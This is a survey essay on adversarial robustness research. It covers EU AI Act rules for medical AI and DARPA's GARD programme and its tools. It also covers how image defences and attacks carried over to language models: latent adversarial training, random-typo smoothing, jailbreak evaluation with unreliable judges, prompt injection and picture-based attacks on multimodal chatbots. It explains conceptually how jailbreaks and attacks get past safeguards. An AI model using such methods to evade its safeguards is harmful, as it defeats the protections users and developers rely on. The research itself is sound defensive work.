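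Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. The manufacturer must state the system's accuracy in the instructions. Paragraph 5 calls for measures against adversarial examples "where appropriate" (European Commission, *Article 15*). The article sets no minimum score, and *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues for standards that depend on the context of use.

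Article 15 of the EU AI Act names adversarial examples but not distribution shift, which has limited medical software more. Its closest requirement is that systems be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in their environment. Article 10 addresses distribution shift more directly by requiring training data to reflect the setting in which people will use the system.

Even the rule on attacks fits Finlayson's examples poorly, because it is aimed at "unauthorised third parties" and the dermatologist and the insurer are authorised users. The European Commission's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence in the AI Act*, written about the draft law, says that the cybersecurity requirement applies to the whole system, not just the model. A manufacturer might therefore meet it partly by having the camera store a digital fingerprint of each image, a defence Finlayson and colleagues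 suggested.

The duty does not apply to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation of July 2026 that amends the AI Act, sets these dates for high-risk systems:

- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, including medical devices. The earlier date was 2 August 2027.
- 2 December 2027 for the separate list of high-risk uses in the Act's Annex III, such as biometric identification. The earlier date was 2 August 2026.

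A device already on the market by its compliance date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This gives manufacturers some reason to leave an old model unchanged, even though patients may need it retrained on newer images. The American plans instead encourage manufacturers to update their models.

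According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, most AI-based medical devices count as high-risk under the AI Act because an outside body has to assess them under existing device laws. MedTech Europe (2026), the industry's trade association, wanted manufacturers to meet the AI requirements through those laws alone. Machinery makers won this treatment in 2026, but medical companies did not. That may still change, because a December 2025 proposal to revise the device laws would limit how far the AI Act applies to medical devices. Taylor Wessing treated the proposal as still open after the political deal of May 2026, while Gleiss Lutz, another law firm, wrote that its broad exemption would not go ahead.

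### Borrowed attacks, home-grown tests

Medical researchers took their attacks almost unchanged from machine learning. Finlayson and colleagues used the PGD attack from Madry's group, ran it with a standard software library and thanked Madry for reviewing their manuscript. Outside imaging, *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification* uses the same attack on heart recordings.

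Research on shift between hospitals takes its basic test, external validation, from medical statistics, where researchers check a prediction rule on patients from elsewhere before doctors rely on it. Zech and colleagues cite Recht's work on newly collected test photographs as a warning, but they compare hospitals using AUCs, confidence intervals and a significance test instead of effective robustness or corruption scores. The WILDS benchmark, in turn, gave machine-learning researchers a hospital shift to work on.

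Medical work on distribution shift appears to have stabilized. Researchers were still running cross-hospital tests in 2025 and 2026, with better designs than in 2018. They had less reason to follow the rest of machine learning to language models because hospitals kept buying software that reads images. The evidence is a handful of studies, mostly of chest X-rays, and does not show whether the number of papers per year is rising. Adversarial work on medical images has produced less, with striking experiments up to 2023 but no documented fraud using such attacks. The 2024 study of misinformation suggests that some of this interest has moved to medical language models.

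## DARPA's GARD programme and public funding

The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) pays universities and companies for research that may matter to the US military years later. From about the start of 2020 until 2024, it ran Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD), a programme on defences against adversarial examples in images, video and sound. Bruce Draper, the programme's manager, said in the Open Source Initiative's 2023 podcast interview *How to secure AI systems* that he knew of no larger project on the subject.

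### What DARPA asked for

DARPA published its call for proposals, *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)*, in February 2019, a year after researchers had broken most of the defences they examined from ICLR 2018. The call describes the field as an arms race in which attacks were winning. Adversarial training was the most promising defence at the time, but it was slow and protected a network only against changes measured in one chosen way.

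DARPA therefore refused to pay for defences against single attacks, and set three goals:

- a theory of what makes models vulnerable, with limits on how well a defence can do against an attacker with given resources;
- general defences that work against broad classes of attack;
- a testbed with realistic scenarios, to find out which defence works best in which situation.

Hava Siegelmann, who started the programme, compared the defence she wanted to an immune system, which remembers each attack and responds better to the next one (DARPA, *Defending Against Adversarial Artificial Intelligence*, 2019).

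DARPA also separated building defences from testing them. An organisation with a contract for defences could not win the contract for the testbed, and a government evaluator designed the scenarios. Unlike most academic work, the programme therefore did not have to trust teams to break their own defences.

Every defence team had to work on still images, using datasets at least as large as ImageNet, and also on sound, video or both. Attackers ranged from those who knew all the model's weights to those who could not even query it. Some attacks tampered with the training data instead of the input. Each phase had to include at least one test in the physical world. DARPA excluded military data, privacy attacks and robustness to ordinary noise, so GARD funded research on attacks but not on distribution shift.

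Teams could use only published attacks, and DARPA would not pay them to invent new ones, even though researchers had learned that most of the failed defences had been broken by new, adaptive attacks. The testbed team could add new attacks as they appeared and adapt them to the scenarios, which would have helped. How much it helped depends on whether the team also adapted the attacks to each defence.

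### Targets for a successful defence

Most academic papers report robust accuracy. DARPA wanted to know how much of the damage a defence repaired, and used four accuracy figures to work it out:

- N, with no attack and no defence;
- P, under attack with no defence;
- B, under attack with an existing baseline defence;
- M, under attack with the new defence.

The Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) is the share of the lost accuracy that the new defence recovers, and the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD) compares that recovery with the baseline's:

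DFOM = (M − P) / (N − P)

DIBD = (M − P) / (B − P).

The call set minimum values for each phase of the programme.

| Input | Phase 1 (12 months) | Phase 2 (18 months) | Phase 3 (18 months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Images | DFOM 0.3, DIBD 1.3 | DFOM 0.7, DIBD 2 | DFOM 0.95, DIBD 3 |
| Sound and video | DFOM 0.3, DIBD 1.3 | DFOM 0.7, DIBD 10 | DFOM 0.95, DIBD 100 |

The CIFAR-10 leaderboard illustrates these measures. An undefended network scores 94.78% on ordinary pictures and 0% under attack. DARPA named Madry's form of adversarial training as an example of a baseline, and the network his group trained this way scores 44.04% under attack. The record under attack, set in 2024, is 73.71%. The record-holder's DFOM is therefore 73.71/94.78 ≈ 0.78, and its DIBD is 73.71/44.04 ≈ 1.67. It would meet one of the two targets for the second phase and miss the other.

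The final targets look out of reach on this test. A DFOM of 0.95 means a robust accuracy of 90%, about the level at which Bartoldson's group expects both networks and people to level off. DIBD is the new defence's DFOM divided by the baseline's, and a DIBD of 3 is impossible here because even a network that lost nothing to the attack would score only 94.78/44.04 ≈ 2.15. Reaching 3 requires a baseline that recovers at most a third of the lost accuracy, and reaching 100 requires one that recovers at most 1%. DARPA seems to have expected existing defences to be almost useless for sound and video.

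GARD's first-phase targets were modest. On CIFAR-10, the network that Carmon and colleagues published in 2019 already had a DFOM of 0.63 and a DIBD of 1.35. GARD's scenarios were harder than CIFAR-10, with bigger images and physical attacks, so this comparison only gives a sense of the scale. DARPA also planned to consider computing time and energy use alongside the scores, so a defence could meet its target and still be impractical.

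Like robust accuracy, both scores come out too high if the evaluator's attack is weak.

### Teams and money

Intel and the Georgia Institute of Technology announced in April 2020 that they would lead one of the GARD teams, with Intel as prime contractor. Intel described the work as a "four-year, multimillion-dollar joint effort". The team started with object detection in pictures and video, and looked for coherence in space, time and meaning, on the idea that an attack on one part of a scene often makes that part inconsistent with the rest. If a detector reports a person in one video frame, a bird in the same place in the next, and a person again in the one after that, the bird is probably a mistake.

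According to Draper, GARD had about 15 partners. Universities developed most of the defence algorithms, while companies and research organisations did most of the testing. The main testers were Two Six Technologies, IBM and MITRE, a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government.

DARPA does not appear to have published a total budget for GARD, and the call left the size of each award open. The clearest figure is for the last year. The Pentagon requested $10 million for GARD in fiscal 2024 and nothing for 2025, because the programme was ending (DefenseScoop's *DARPA transitions new technology to shield military AI systems from trickery*). DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) shows one of the agency's AI budget lines rising from $96.9 million in 2019 to a requested $161.2 million in 2020, and attributes the increase to new AI programmes. That line is a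 poor guide to GARD's cost because it funds applied research, and the call describes GARD as basic research.

### Armory, ART, APRICOT and the test dummies

In December 2021 DARPA released four sets of tools and data that anyone could use, and credited them to researchers at Two Six, IBM, MITRE, the University of Chicago and Google (DARPA, 2021).

In Armory, the testbed, a researcher writes a configuration file that names a model, a dataset, an attack and a defence. Armory then runs the test in a container, a package that includes all the software the test needs. Another laboratory can run the same file and should get the same result. Researchers can swap one attack or defence for another without rewriting the rest because they all use the same programming interface (PyPI's *Adversarial Robustness Test Bed*).

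That interface comes from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), a library that IBM started outside GARD. ART has code for four kinds of attack: changing a model's inputs, tampering with its training data, copying the model by sending it queries, and recovering private facts about the training data. GARD paid to extend ART. IBM has since donated it to the Linux Foundation, which hosts open-source projects (IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*).

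APRICOT is a set of photographs of printed adversarial patches for testing object detectors. Researchers can use it to test a defence against such patches without making and photographing their own.

Google contributed a set of "test dummies", defences that its researchers knew to be broken, each based on a common idea for protecting a network. Researchers could practise attacking them and learn how a weak test makes a bad defence look good. Of the four releases, this one dealt most directly with the mistakes that had misled the field, though it trained people and did not test new defences.

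Researchers began using the tools quickly. *Segment and Complete* (2021), a defence that looks for adversarial patches in an image before object detection, cites both Armory and APRICOT. By 2023 GARD had expanded well beyond labelling single pictures. Armory had reached "Eval 7", and Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of armory-testbed* mentions attacks in CARLA, a driving simulator, and tests of object tracking and of detectors trained on poisoned data.

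In March 2024 Matt Turek, deputy director of the DARPA office in charge of GARD, said that DARPA had given some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office, which helps the armed services adopt AI and could adapt the tools to military uses. As an example of an attack, Turek described a sticker that makes a model mistake a tank for a school bus. DefenseScoop's coverage does not name any military system that uses the defences.

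### Did the defences hold?

DARPA does not appear to have published scores against GARD's DFOM and DIBD targets. This is the largest gap in the programme's public record, because GARD set numerical goals and separated testers from builders to produce trustworthy numbers. Individual teams published papers, but there seems to be no public table showing how well each defence withstood adaptive attacks in the government's scenarios.

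Turek said that GARD had "built state-of-the-art defenses", a description that fits any defence that beats its rivals, however weak those rivals are. In 2023 Draper expected attackers and defenders to keep adapting to each other, and he did not think anyone would find a single defence that worked forever. He wanted developers to use ART so that each new defence could reach them quickly.

Cryptographers can say how much security a longer key adds, but Draper said that the field had no equivalent for neural networks and that "the practice is ahead of the theory". Measured against its three goals from 2019, GARD delivered the testbed and made the least progress on theory. It is hard to judge from outside the programme how well its defences worked.

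*ARMOR* (2026) later tested defences on the same kind of problem, using detectors that find objects in aerial images and patches designed with knowledge of each defence. The undefended detector's confidence in the objects fell to between 0.14 and 0.30, on a scale from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning, randomized smoothing and two methods that search for patches did about as badly. Only the paper's own defence did much better, at 0.62, but its inventors ran the test, so a stronger attack may lower that figure. The experiment was not part of GARD and did not necessarily include the programme's best defences, but it suggests that patches remained a largely unsolved problem two years after GARD ended.

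### Tools after the money stopped

DARPA programmes are temporary by design, and Draper hoped an open-source community would take over. He expected IBM to maintain ART and Two Six to maintain Armory once the funding ended in 2024.

Development of both versions of Armory seems to have stopped within months of the programme's end. Ecosyste.ms dates the last change to the original code to January 2024. Two Six had meanwhile built *Armory-library*, a simpler version for general users, but Ecosyste.ms lists its latest release as June 2024.

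ART has fared better, with about 1.9 million downloads in total and 27,716 in the most recent 30 days counted, according to pepy.tech's *adversarial-robustness-toolbox*. Many of those come from automated systems that reinstall the software each time they run, so the number of users is much smaller. The latest version listed on pepy.tech dates from July 2025, and OpenTrain's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* lists the last code change as about December 2025.

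ART is popular, but it has not always been maintained promptly. A vulnerability published in 2026, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10, affects ART up to that July 2025 version (releasealert.dev's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox*). One component loads model files without checking them for hidden instructions, so an attacker who plants a malicious file where the component will load it can run code on the computer doing the robustness test (Debian's *CVE-2026-31229*). The flaw is an ordinary software bug, unrelated to adversarial examples.

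### Who pays now

DARPA has shifted its funding towards trustworthy AI in general. Its 2025 budget request included nothing for GARD but $310 million for AI Forward, an initiative on AI that works reliably and interacts appropriately with people. Two newer DARPA programmes take up parts of GARD's work. AI Quantified, announced in 2024, seeks mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do, which is close to GARD's goal of a theory. SABER, from 2025, is building a team to attack AI-enabled battlefield systems and find their weaknesses, which extends GARD's testing work to the military systems it had excluded. Neither programme focuses on image classifiers, though battlefield systems often use cameras.

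The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic computer science, started a programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems in 2023, with some funding from the charitable funder Open Philanthropy. It also covered machine learning in general. In 2025 the NSF cancelled more than a thousand existing grants, many of them on diversity, misinformation or education, and the White House proposed cutting the agency's budget by more than half. It is unclear whether robustness research lost any grants.

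Verification has a more visible set of funders, because Ladner and colleagues thank them in the report on the 2026 competition:

- SafeIntelligence and MathWorks paid for the computing. MathWorks makes MATLAB, which two of the competing verifiers, CORA and NNV, need in order to run.
- The US Air Force's research office supported the researchers through three awards and a summer fellowship programme.
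- The NSF supported them through five grants.
- DARPA supported them through Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR), a programme on systems that combine neural networks with explicit logical rules.
- The German Research Foundation (DFG) gave one grant, which by its number appears to belong to Matthias Althoff's group in Munich, the developers of CORA.

The competition report lists grant numbers but not each grant's purpose, so it doesn't show how much of the money pays for work on image classifiers, which make up about a third of the benchmarks. ANSR's subject suggests that DARPA is more interested in assuring whole systems than in a classifier's behaviour inside an ℓ∞ ball.

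American award numbers usually include the year, so they also show when the agencies made their commitments. The newest award in the list is the ANSR contract, from 2023, and the NSF grants date from 2021 and 2022. Researchers were therefore still relying partly on funding decisions made before or just after ChatGPT appeared, and the list is little evidence of what the same agencies would fund today.

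Computing costs are a more immediate problem for the organisers, because they run every entry on rented machines and the number of tools and benchmarks grows each year. In 2026 they published their evaluation software so that teams could test entries on their own servers first, and they are considering moving the competition off Amazon's cloud.

Dedicated public funding for vision robustness shrank when GARD ended. Language models did not cause GARD to end, since DARPA had set its 48-month length in 2019, almost four years before ChatGPT, and rarely renews a programme in the same form. They may have influenced what came next, because DARPA replaced GARD with broader programmes rather than another on deceptive images. ART is the part of GARD that most clearly survived. It is still downloaded steadily but has had little recent development. Verification kept a mix of public and private support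 through 2026, but most of that money was committed years earlier, so the next round of grants will be better evidence of whether governments still want to fund it.

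## What language-model research took over from vision robustness

By the time GARD ended in 2024, safety researchers worried mostly about language models and were already trying the image defences on them. In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini explains why this seemed natural. In ordinary use, chatbots look aligned, meaning that they behave as their developers intend, but developers need them to stay aligned in the worst case. Image classifiers had shown the same gap between ordinary and worst-case behaviour for ten years.

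Attacks on image classifiers had three features that made them easier to study, and attacks on text-only chatbots usually have none of them. The attacker could change an image only within a fixed distance of the original. Pixel values are close to continuous, so a gradient could guide the search for an attack. And anyone could check whether an attack had worked by comparing the classifier's label with the image.

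### Adversarial training on activations

At each step of adversarial training, engineers compute new images that are close to the hardest for an image classifier and train it on them. In the simplest version for chatbots, developers collect prompts that have already got past a model's safeguards and train the model to refuse them. The model learns to resist known attacks, which may not be the strongest ones. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a revised version of their 2025 paper, count this training among several ad hoc methods that have replaced principled defences.

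Developers rely on lists because computing strong attacks on text is hard. A gradient predicts what happens when an input moves a tiny distance. Pixels allow such moves, since a red value can go from 200 to 201. Language models read tokens, which are words or parts of words, and no token is slightly different from "cat". Swapping it for another token is a jump that the gradient may predict badly. The number of possible inputs is not the main obstacle, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens gives 10^100 possible texts of 20 tokens, far fewer than the 17^3,072 pictures in the ball around a small image.

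Researchers get around this by attacking the model's internal numbers during training. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and each later layer computes new lists, called activations. These are continuous, so PGD works on them. Latent adversarial training uses almost the same formula as Madry's group:

min over θ of E(x, y) [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, h(x) + δ, y) ].

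Here *x* might be a harmful request, *y* a refusal, and *h(x)* the activations at a chosen layer. The engineer runs the model up to that layer, shifts the activations to make the refusal less likely, runs the remaining layers, and adjusts the weights to make it likely again. Training on ordinary conversations as well keeps the model from learning to refuse everything.

This uses the ball again, but its points mean something different. Every whole-number point in the image ball is a picture an attacker could submit. At a language model's first layer, only the 100,000 points that belong to tokens can occur, so almost no other point in the ball corresponds to text anybody could type. A reworded version of the same request may also produce activations far outside the ball. Training can therefore protect against impossible attacks and miss real ones. It may still help in practice, but a model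 that resists attacks on its activations won't necessarily resist attacks made through text.

Researchers were still trying to make adversarial training more efficient in July 2026, when *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* appeared. It cites the 2017 paper from Madry's group.

### Smoothing with random typos

In 2023 Alexander Robey and colleagues adapted randomized smoothing to prompts. Their defence has four steps:

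1. Make several copies of the prompt and change a random share of the characters in each.
2. Have the model answer every copy.
3. Decide for each answer whether the model has gone along with a harmful request.
4. Take a majority vote and return one of the answers on the winning side.

This defence works well against computed strings of characters, which tend to be fragile. Suppose a 100-character attack string stops working once two of its characters change, and the defence changes each character with probability 10%. The string still works in a given copy with probability 0.9^100 + 100 × 0.1 × 0.9^99 ≈ 0.0003, so the model refuses nearly every copy.

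Typos do less to disrupt a harmful request in plain English, because a model can read through them much as a person can. Rando and colleagues note that many successful attacks use techniques such as role-play or social engineering, while automated searches typically produce gibberish. Random typos therefore protect best against automated attacks, which human experts already outperform.

The certificate from image smoothing doesn't carry over well to text either. It covers every change smaller than a radius *R*, but someone writing a jailbreak can rewrite the whole prompt. A guarantee about text therefore needs a different limit on the attacker. The defence for retrieved documents that Mittal and Wagner co-wrote for SaTML assumes that the attacker can plant only a few false documents.

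Votes are also harder to count for chatbots. An image classifier's votes are labels from a fixed list, but two chatbot answers rarely match word for word, so they have to be sorted into refusals and harmful answers before the vote. Any sorting error carries over into the count.

### Adaptive attacks without a standard attacker

Language-model researchers adopted the rule that a defence must be tested against attacks designed specifically for it. Some also overestimated the robustness of their defences, the same error that had led vision researchers to adopt the rule. Rando and colleagues cite several studies from 2024 in which closer testing showed that chatbot defences were less robust than first reported.

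The rule is harder to apply to text. RobustBench could use one program, AutoAttack, as a standard test because automated attacks on image classifiers outperformed people. Rando and colleagues cite a 2024 study in which people still beat automated methods at attacking language models. A defender whose program finds no successful attack has therefore learned little, and hiring experts to attack every new defence is expensive and hard to repeat.

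Many leading models run on their developers' servers, and the developers often update them without notice. If an attack works in March and fails in April, an outside researcher can't tell whether a defence improved, a filter changed or the company blocked that one prompt.

Shared software addresses part of the problem for models with public weights. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) is a toolbox for robustness research on language models, similar to IBM's ART for other kinds of model. It makes attacks easier to repeat but doesn't make up for the lack of human experts.

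### Errors that nobody can check cheaply

A program can score an attack on a classifier by comparing two labels, but scoring a jailbreak requires judging whether the answer is harmful. In early studies, researchers searched answers for stock refusal phrases and counted any answer without one as a success, even if it was harmless nonsense. Researchers now usually have another language model judge the answers.

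*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), from Leo Schwinn's group in Munich and colleagues in Montreal, tested how well such judges work under attack. The researchers ran five attack methods against four models with public weights, using 100 harmful requests from a standard benchmark. People rated 6,642 of the answers from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and ratings of 3 or higher counted as harmful. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless answers, four widely used judges did little better than chance. One judge was right 45% of the time on one model's answers to unaltered requests and 58% on another's.

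For these figures, people rated only answers that a fifth automatic judge had already flagged as harmful. This leaves out plain refusals, which are easy to judge, and keeps the answers that the fifth judge wrongly flagged. The other judges would almost certainly do much better on all answers together. But researchers count flagged answers when they report an attack's success rate, so these are the answers that matter for published results.

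Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000, an attack that tries 10,000 variations of a request will collect about ten false alarms and count as a success, even if the model never complied. The Munich group corrects for this by multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, the share of flagged answers that people also rate as harmful. With a reported rate of 90% and a precision of 30%, the corrected rate is 27%. In one of the group's comparisons, the attack with the highest reported success rate had the lowest rate after correction.

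Combining judges did not solve the problem, because they sometimes agreed almost unanimously on the wrong verdict. Collecting several flagged answers for each request helped more. If each answer has a 30% chance of being truly harmful and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one is harmful rises from 30% with one answer to 83% with five. The group also picked out 41 requests that are easier to judge, but average accuracy on them was still poor, at 70%. Even that figure is probably too high, because the group chose the requests by how well the judges had done on them.

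### The argument that the new problems are harder

Rando and colleagues argue that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. The 2025 title described the problems as "getting harder", and the title for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026 says that the field "Is Not Making Any Progress". They support this argument with six research problems, summarized here with the corresponding image problem where there is one.

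| Problem | With image classifiers | With language models |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious inputs | A slightly altered picture gets the wrong label | Any text may count as an attack, and "harmful" has no formal definition |
| Tampering with training data | A chosen mark on a picture triggers a chosen label | The triggered behaviour is vague, and a proper test may mean training a model for millions of dollars |
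| Finding out whether an item was in the training data | Researchers compare it with pictures they held back | Developers rarely publish the data, which may hold many near-copies of the item |
| Unlearning | Remove the influence of one picture | Remove a whole subject, such as bioweapons, but keep biology |
| Attackers who retrain the model | Not studied, since they could simply ruin its accuracy | The model should stay safe even after retraining |
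| Prompt injection | No close equivalent | Instructions hidden in a web page or document take control of the model |

Prompt injection fits the argument least well. The attacker's goal is often concrete, such as making an assistant send an email, and a program can check whether the email was sent. Evaluation is still difficult because the range of attacks is unlimited and a realistic test environment is hard to build.

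Rando and colleagues also answer several objections, including that ℓp balls were only ever a proxy and researchers have at last moved on to the real problem. They accept that the ball was a proxy. Researchers could have set similar artificial limits for text, such as allowing jailbreaks only a fixed number of added words, but mostly chose not to. The objection is a reason to study the new problems, but it doesn't provide a way to measure progress on them.

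Another objection is that forbidding a behaviour may be easier than classifying correctly. A classifier has to label pictures of guacamole "guacamole" and never give pictures of cats that label, while a chatbot only has to avoid ever explaining how to build a bomb. But a model can express the same knowledge in many forms, and an attacker can split a harmful question into harmless-looking parts. Some researchers have looked for directions in a model's activations that indicate forbidden behaviour. Rando and colleagues note that image researchers built detectors for adversarial examples on similar principles, and that later attacks defeated them.

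Layered safeguards are the most practical response. A company can put filters before and after the model and watch for suspicious accounts. If three checks each miss 10% of attacks and their misses are independent, only one attack in 1,000 gets past all of them, but the misses may not be independent because attackers look for inputs that confuse every layer at once. Rando and colleagues grant that these systems protect users but object that their complexity and secrecy stop outsiders from testing them properly. The protection is worth this drawback for a company that has to reduce harm now, but the drawback is serious for a researcher who wants to know whether the field understands the problem.

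Finally, newer models are harder to attack than older ones. Rando and colleagues accept that this may be true on average, but they see hardly any improvement in the worst case because most models still produce harmful answers under attack. Their argument is therefore narrower than the new title, which would also rule out an average improvement.

### Simpler targets

Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) draw a similar lesson in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*. Many image defences failed under later tests, and they want language-model research to avoid repeating those failures by choosing measurable and reproducible objectives.

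Researchers can test an attack on an image classifier by increasing its budget, which is how much it may change the image. A larger budget should never make a good attack less successful, and an unlimited budget should bring accuracy down to zero, because the attacker could replace the image entirely. If accuracy stays at 30% even then, the attack is broken. Jailbreaks have no such budget to increase, so researchers can't run this test and may not notice that an attack is weak.

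A simpler objective could restore the missing features. For example, the model's weights might be public, and the attacker might be allowed to add at most 20 tokens to a request, succeeding only if the model produces one exact, harmless sentence. A program could score the result, another laboratory could repeat the test, and raising the token limit should never make the attack less successful.

Rando and colleagues argue that researchers who can't solve carefully limited problems have little hope with vaguer ones. That is persuasive, but it doesn't show that solving the limited problems would help with real jailbreaks. Robustness inside the ℓp ball, for example, gave little protection against stickers on road signs. Simple objectives are therefore better suited to showing that a defence fails than to showing that a chatbot is safe.

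The study of judges that Schwinn's group published a year later supports their case for more measurable objectives.

### Images as a way into chatbots

Image attacks returned once chatbots could read pictures. A typical multimodal model has a vision encoder, often CLIP, that turns a picture into lists of numbers. A small network converts these into the form the language model uses for tokens, so the model can read picture and text together. Pixels are continuous and the attacker can again keep the change inside an ℓ∞ ball, so PGD works as it did on classifiers. "Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?" (Carlini et al., 2023) found multimodal models easy to attack through pictures, although the automated text attacks of the time were too weak to be reliable.

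The loss changes slightly because the correct answer is a sentence. The model gives each token of that sentence a probability, and the loss is the sum of the negative logarithms of those probabilities. If the answer is "a red bus" and the model gives the three words probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 + 0.69 ≈ 1.02.

Fox, Buchanan and Papadopoulos (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models*, used PGD to attack two open vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5-13B and Meta's Llama 3.2 Vision, as they answered questions about pictures. Llama was less accurate without an attack but lost less accuracy under one, especially at larger perturbation budgets. Fox and colleagues conclude that robustness doesn't necessarily correlate with ordinary benchmark scores. But a smaller drop alone is weak evidence of robustness, because a model that starts lower has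 less accuracy to lose.

Attackers may not need the target model's weights. The survey *An Investigation of Visual Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2025) describes work in which attacks computed on public CLIP models, combined with queries to the target, often led other large models to give the answer the attacker wanted. The survey also calls visual robustness a prerequisite for preventing visual hallucinations, in which a model describes things that aren't in the picture. *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026) was still examining robustness claims about these encoders in October 2026.

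### Whether a robust encoder stays robust

The obvious defence is to replace the vision encoder with an adversarially trained one. FARE and Sim-CLIP, two widely used versions, are CLIP encoders fine-tuned on adversarial images with their output kept close to the original CLIP's, so that anyone can swap them into an existing chatbot. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026, *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*) suspected that this restriction limits robustness. They took encoders that others had adversarially trained without the restriction, and trained the rest of LLaVA-1.5-7B, a small open model, to work with each.

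They tested each model on captioning and question answering, using 500 images from each of six datasets. Captions get a CIDEr score, which measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The tests use strong PGD-based attacks with a perturbation budget of 8/255, twice that used in training. The table gives averages over the two captioning datasets and the four question-answering datasets.

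| Vision encoder | Captions, no attack | Captions, attack | Questions, no attack | Questions, attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP | 100.3 | 1.1 | 54.5% | 0% |
| FARE | 87.6 | 13.0 | 48.5% | 14.2% |
| Small classifier, adversarially trained on ImageNet | 54.3 | 7.3 | 36.6% | 10.1% |
| Large CLIP-style model, adversarially trained on web pictures and captions | 96.1 | 41.6 | 51.9% | 25.9% |
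| The same, with adversarial training of the chatbot | 92.1 | 43.5 | 49.4% | 30.2% |
| Ordinary CLIP, with adversarial training of the chatbot | 54.8 | 0 | 36.5% | 0% |

The larger model keeps some of the encoder's robustness. With the best encoder and no further adversarial training, the chatbot kept about 43% of its caption score and half of its accuracy on questions under attack, but it answered only about one question in four correctly. FARE's figures may differ from the originally published ones because Malik and colleagues retrained it for larger images.

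The last row is the most useful result for anyone planning a defence. With an ordinary CLIP encoder, adversarial training of the whole chatbot lowered both scores on unaltered pictures and left both at zero under attack. Another group reported a similar failure at about the same time. The same training helped when the encoder was already robust, but only if its weights stayed fixed. When Malik and colleagues let the training adjust the encoder too, the caption score under attack fell from 43.5 to 35.1. They infer that a language model can't compensate for fragile visual features.

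They also conclude that adversarial training on pictures with captions is the critical factor. Their evidence for this is weaker, because the small ImageNet classifier differs from the best encoder in its size and in the amount and variety of its training pictures, as well as in lacking captions. Fang and colleagues had found that CLIP's robustness to ordinary distribution shift came from varied pictures and not from captions as such. Testing whether captions help against attacks would require an experiment that varies the captions but keeps the pictures fixed.

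The robust models also produced much less toxic text when Malik and colleagues paired altered pictures with harmful prompts, although nobody had trained them against jailbreaks. This supports using simple objectives, since training against bounded pixel changes reduced a harm that is much harder to define. But the picture attacks were of the kind the models had been trained to resist, so the result doesn't extend to text jailbreaks.

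Malik and colleagues also tried adding random noise to each picture before passing it to an ordinary model. This resembles randomized smoothing without the vote or the certificate. The noise raised scores under attack from near zero to about the level of the robust models, and it still helped when the attacker knew about it and averaged over many random draws. It failed against an adaptive attacker with full access, and the researchers describe it as a practical defence only when the attacker lacks that access.

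### Where the researchers went

Author lists show most clearly that researchers moved from vision robustness to language models. Eight researchers wrote the 2020 paper that introduced RobustBench. Five of them (Francesco Croce, Maksym Andriushchenko, Vikash Sehwag, Edoardo Debenedetti and Nicolas Flammarion) also co-wrote JailbreakBench, a 2024 benchmark meant to do for jailbreaks what RobustBench did for adversarial examples. Tramèr was another co-author of JailbreakBench.

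Other careers followed different routes:

- **Nicholas Carlini** had moved to Anthropic by the time the paper by Rando and colleagues reached ICML. So had Javier Rando, who was at ETH Zurich when they presented the first version at an IEEE workshop in 2025.
- **Florian Tramèr** stayed at ETH Zurich but changed subject. He co-wrote AgentDojo, a 2024 test environment for prompt injection in which a program can check whether an attack succeeded.
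- **Eric Wong**, who had worked on early stopping in adversarial training, co-wrote the 2023 defence with random typos and a paper on automated jailbreaks that appeared at SaTML in 2025.
- **Matthias Hein**, who devised AutoAttack with Croce, kept working on vision. He and Croce were among the researchers who built FARE, and Malik and colleagues based their attacks on a procedure from his group.
- **Leo Schwinn** worked on both subjects at once. In 2024 he co-wrote a NeurIPS paper on certified robustness for images and another on adversarial training for language models.

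These are prominent people whose later work is easy to trace, so judging by them may overstate how many researchers moved. A doctoral student who published two papers on CIFAR-10 and then took a job outside research would not appear in any of these lists.

Language-model research took over the people and testing habits of vision robustness more fully than its defences. Adversarial training is still used, but the bounded set of perturbations it trains against no longer describes what an attacker can do. The general certificates that smoothing provides for image classifiers have no good equivalent for free text. The methods transferred best to chatbots that accept images, where the attacker's changes are again bounded and continuous. Even there, the best model in the 2026 tests answered fewer than a third of the questions correctly under attack.
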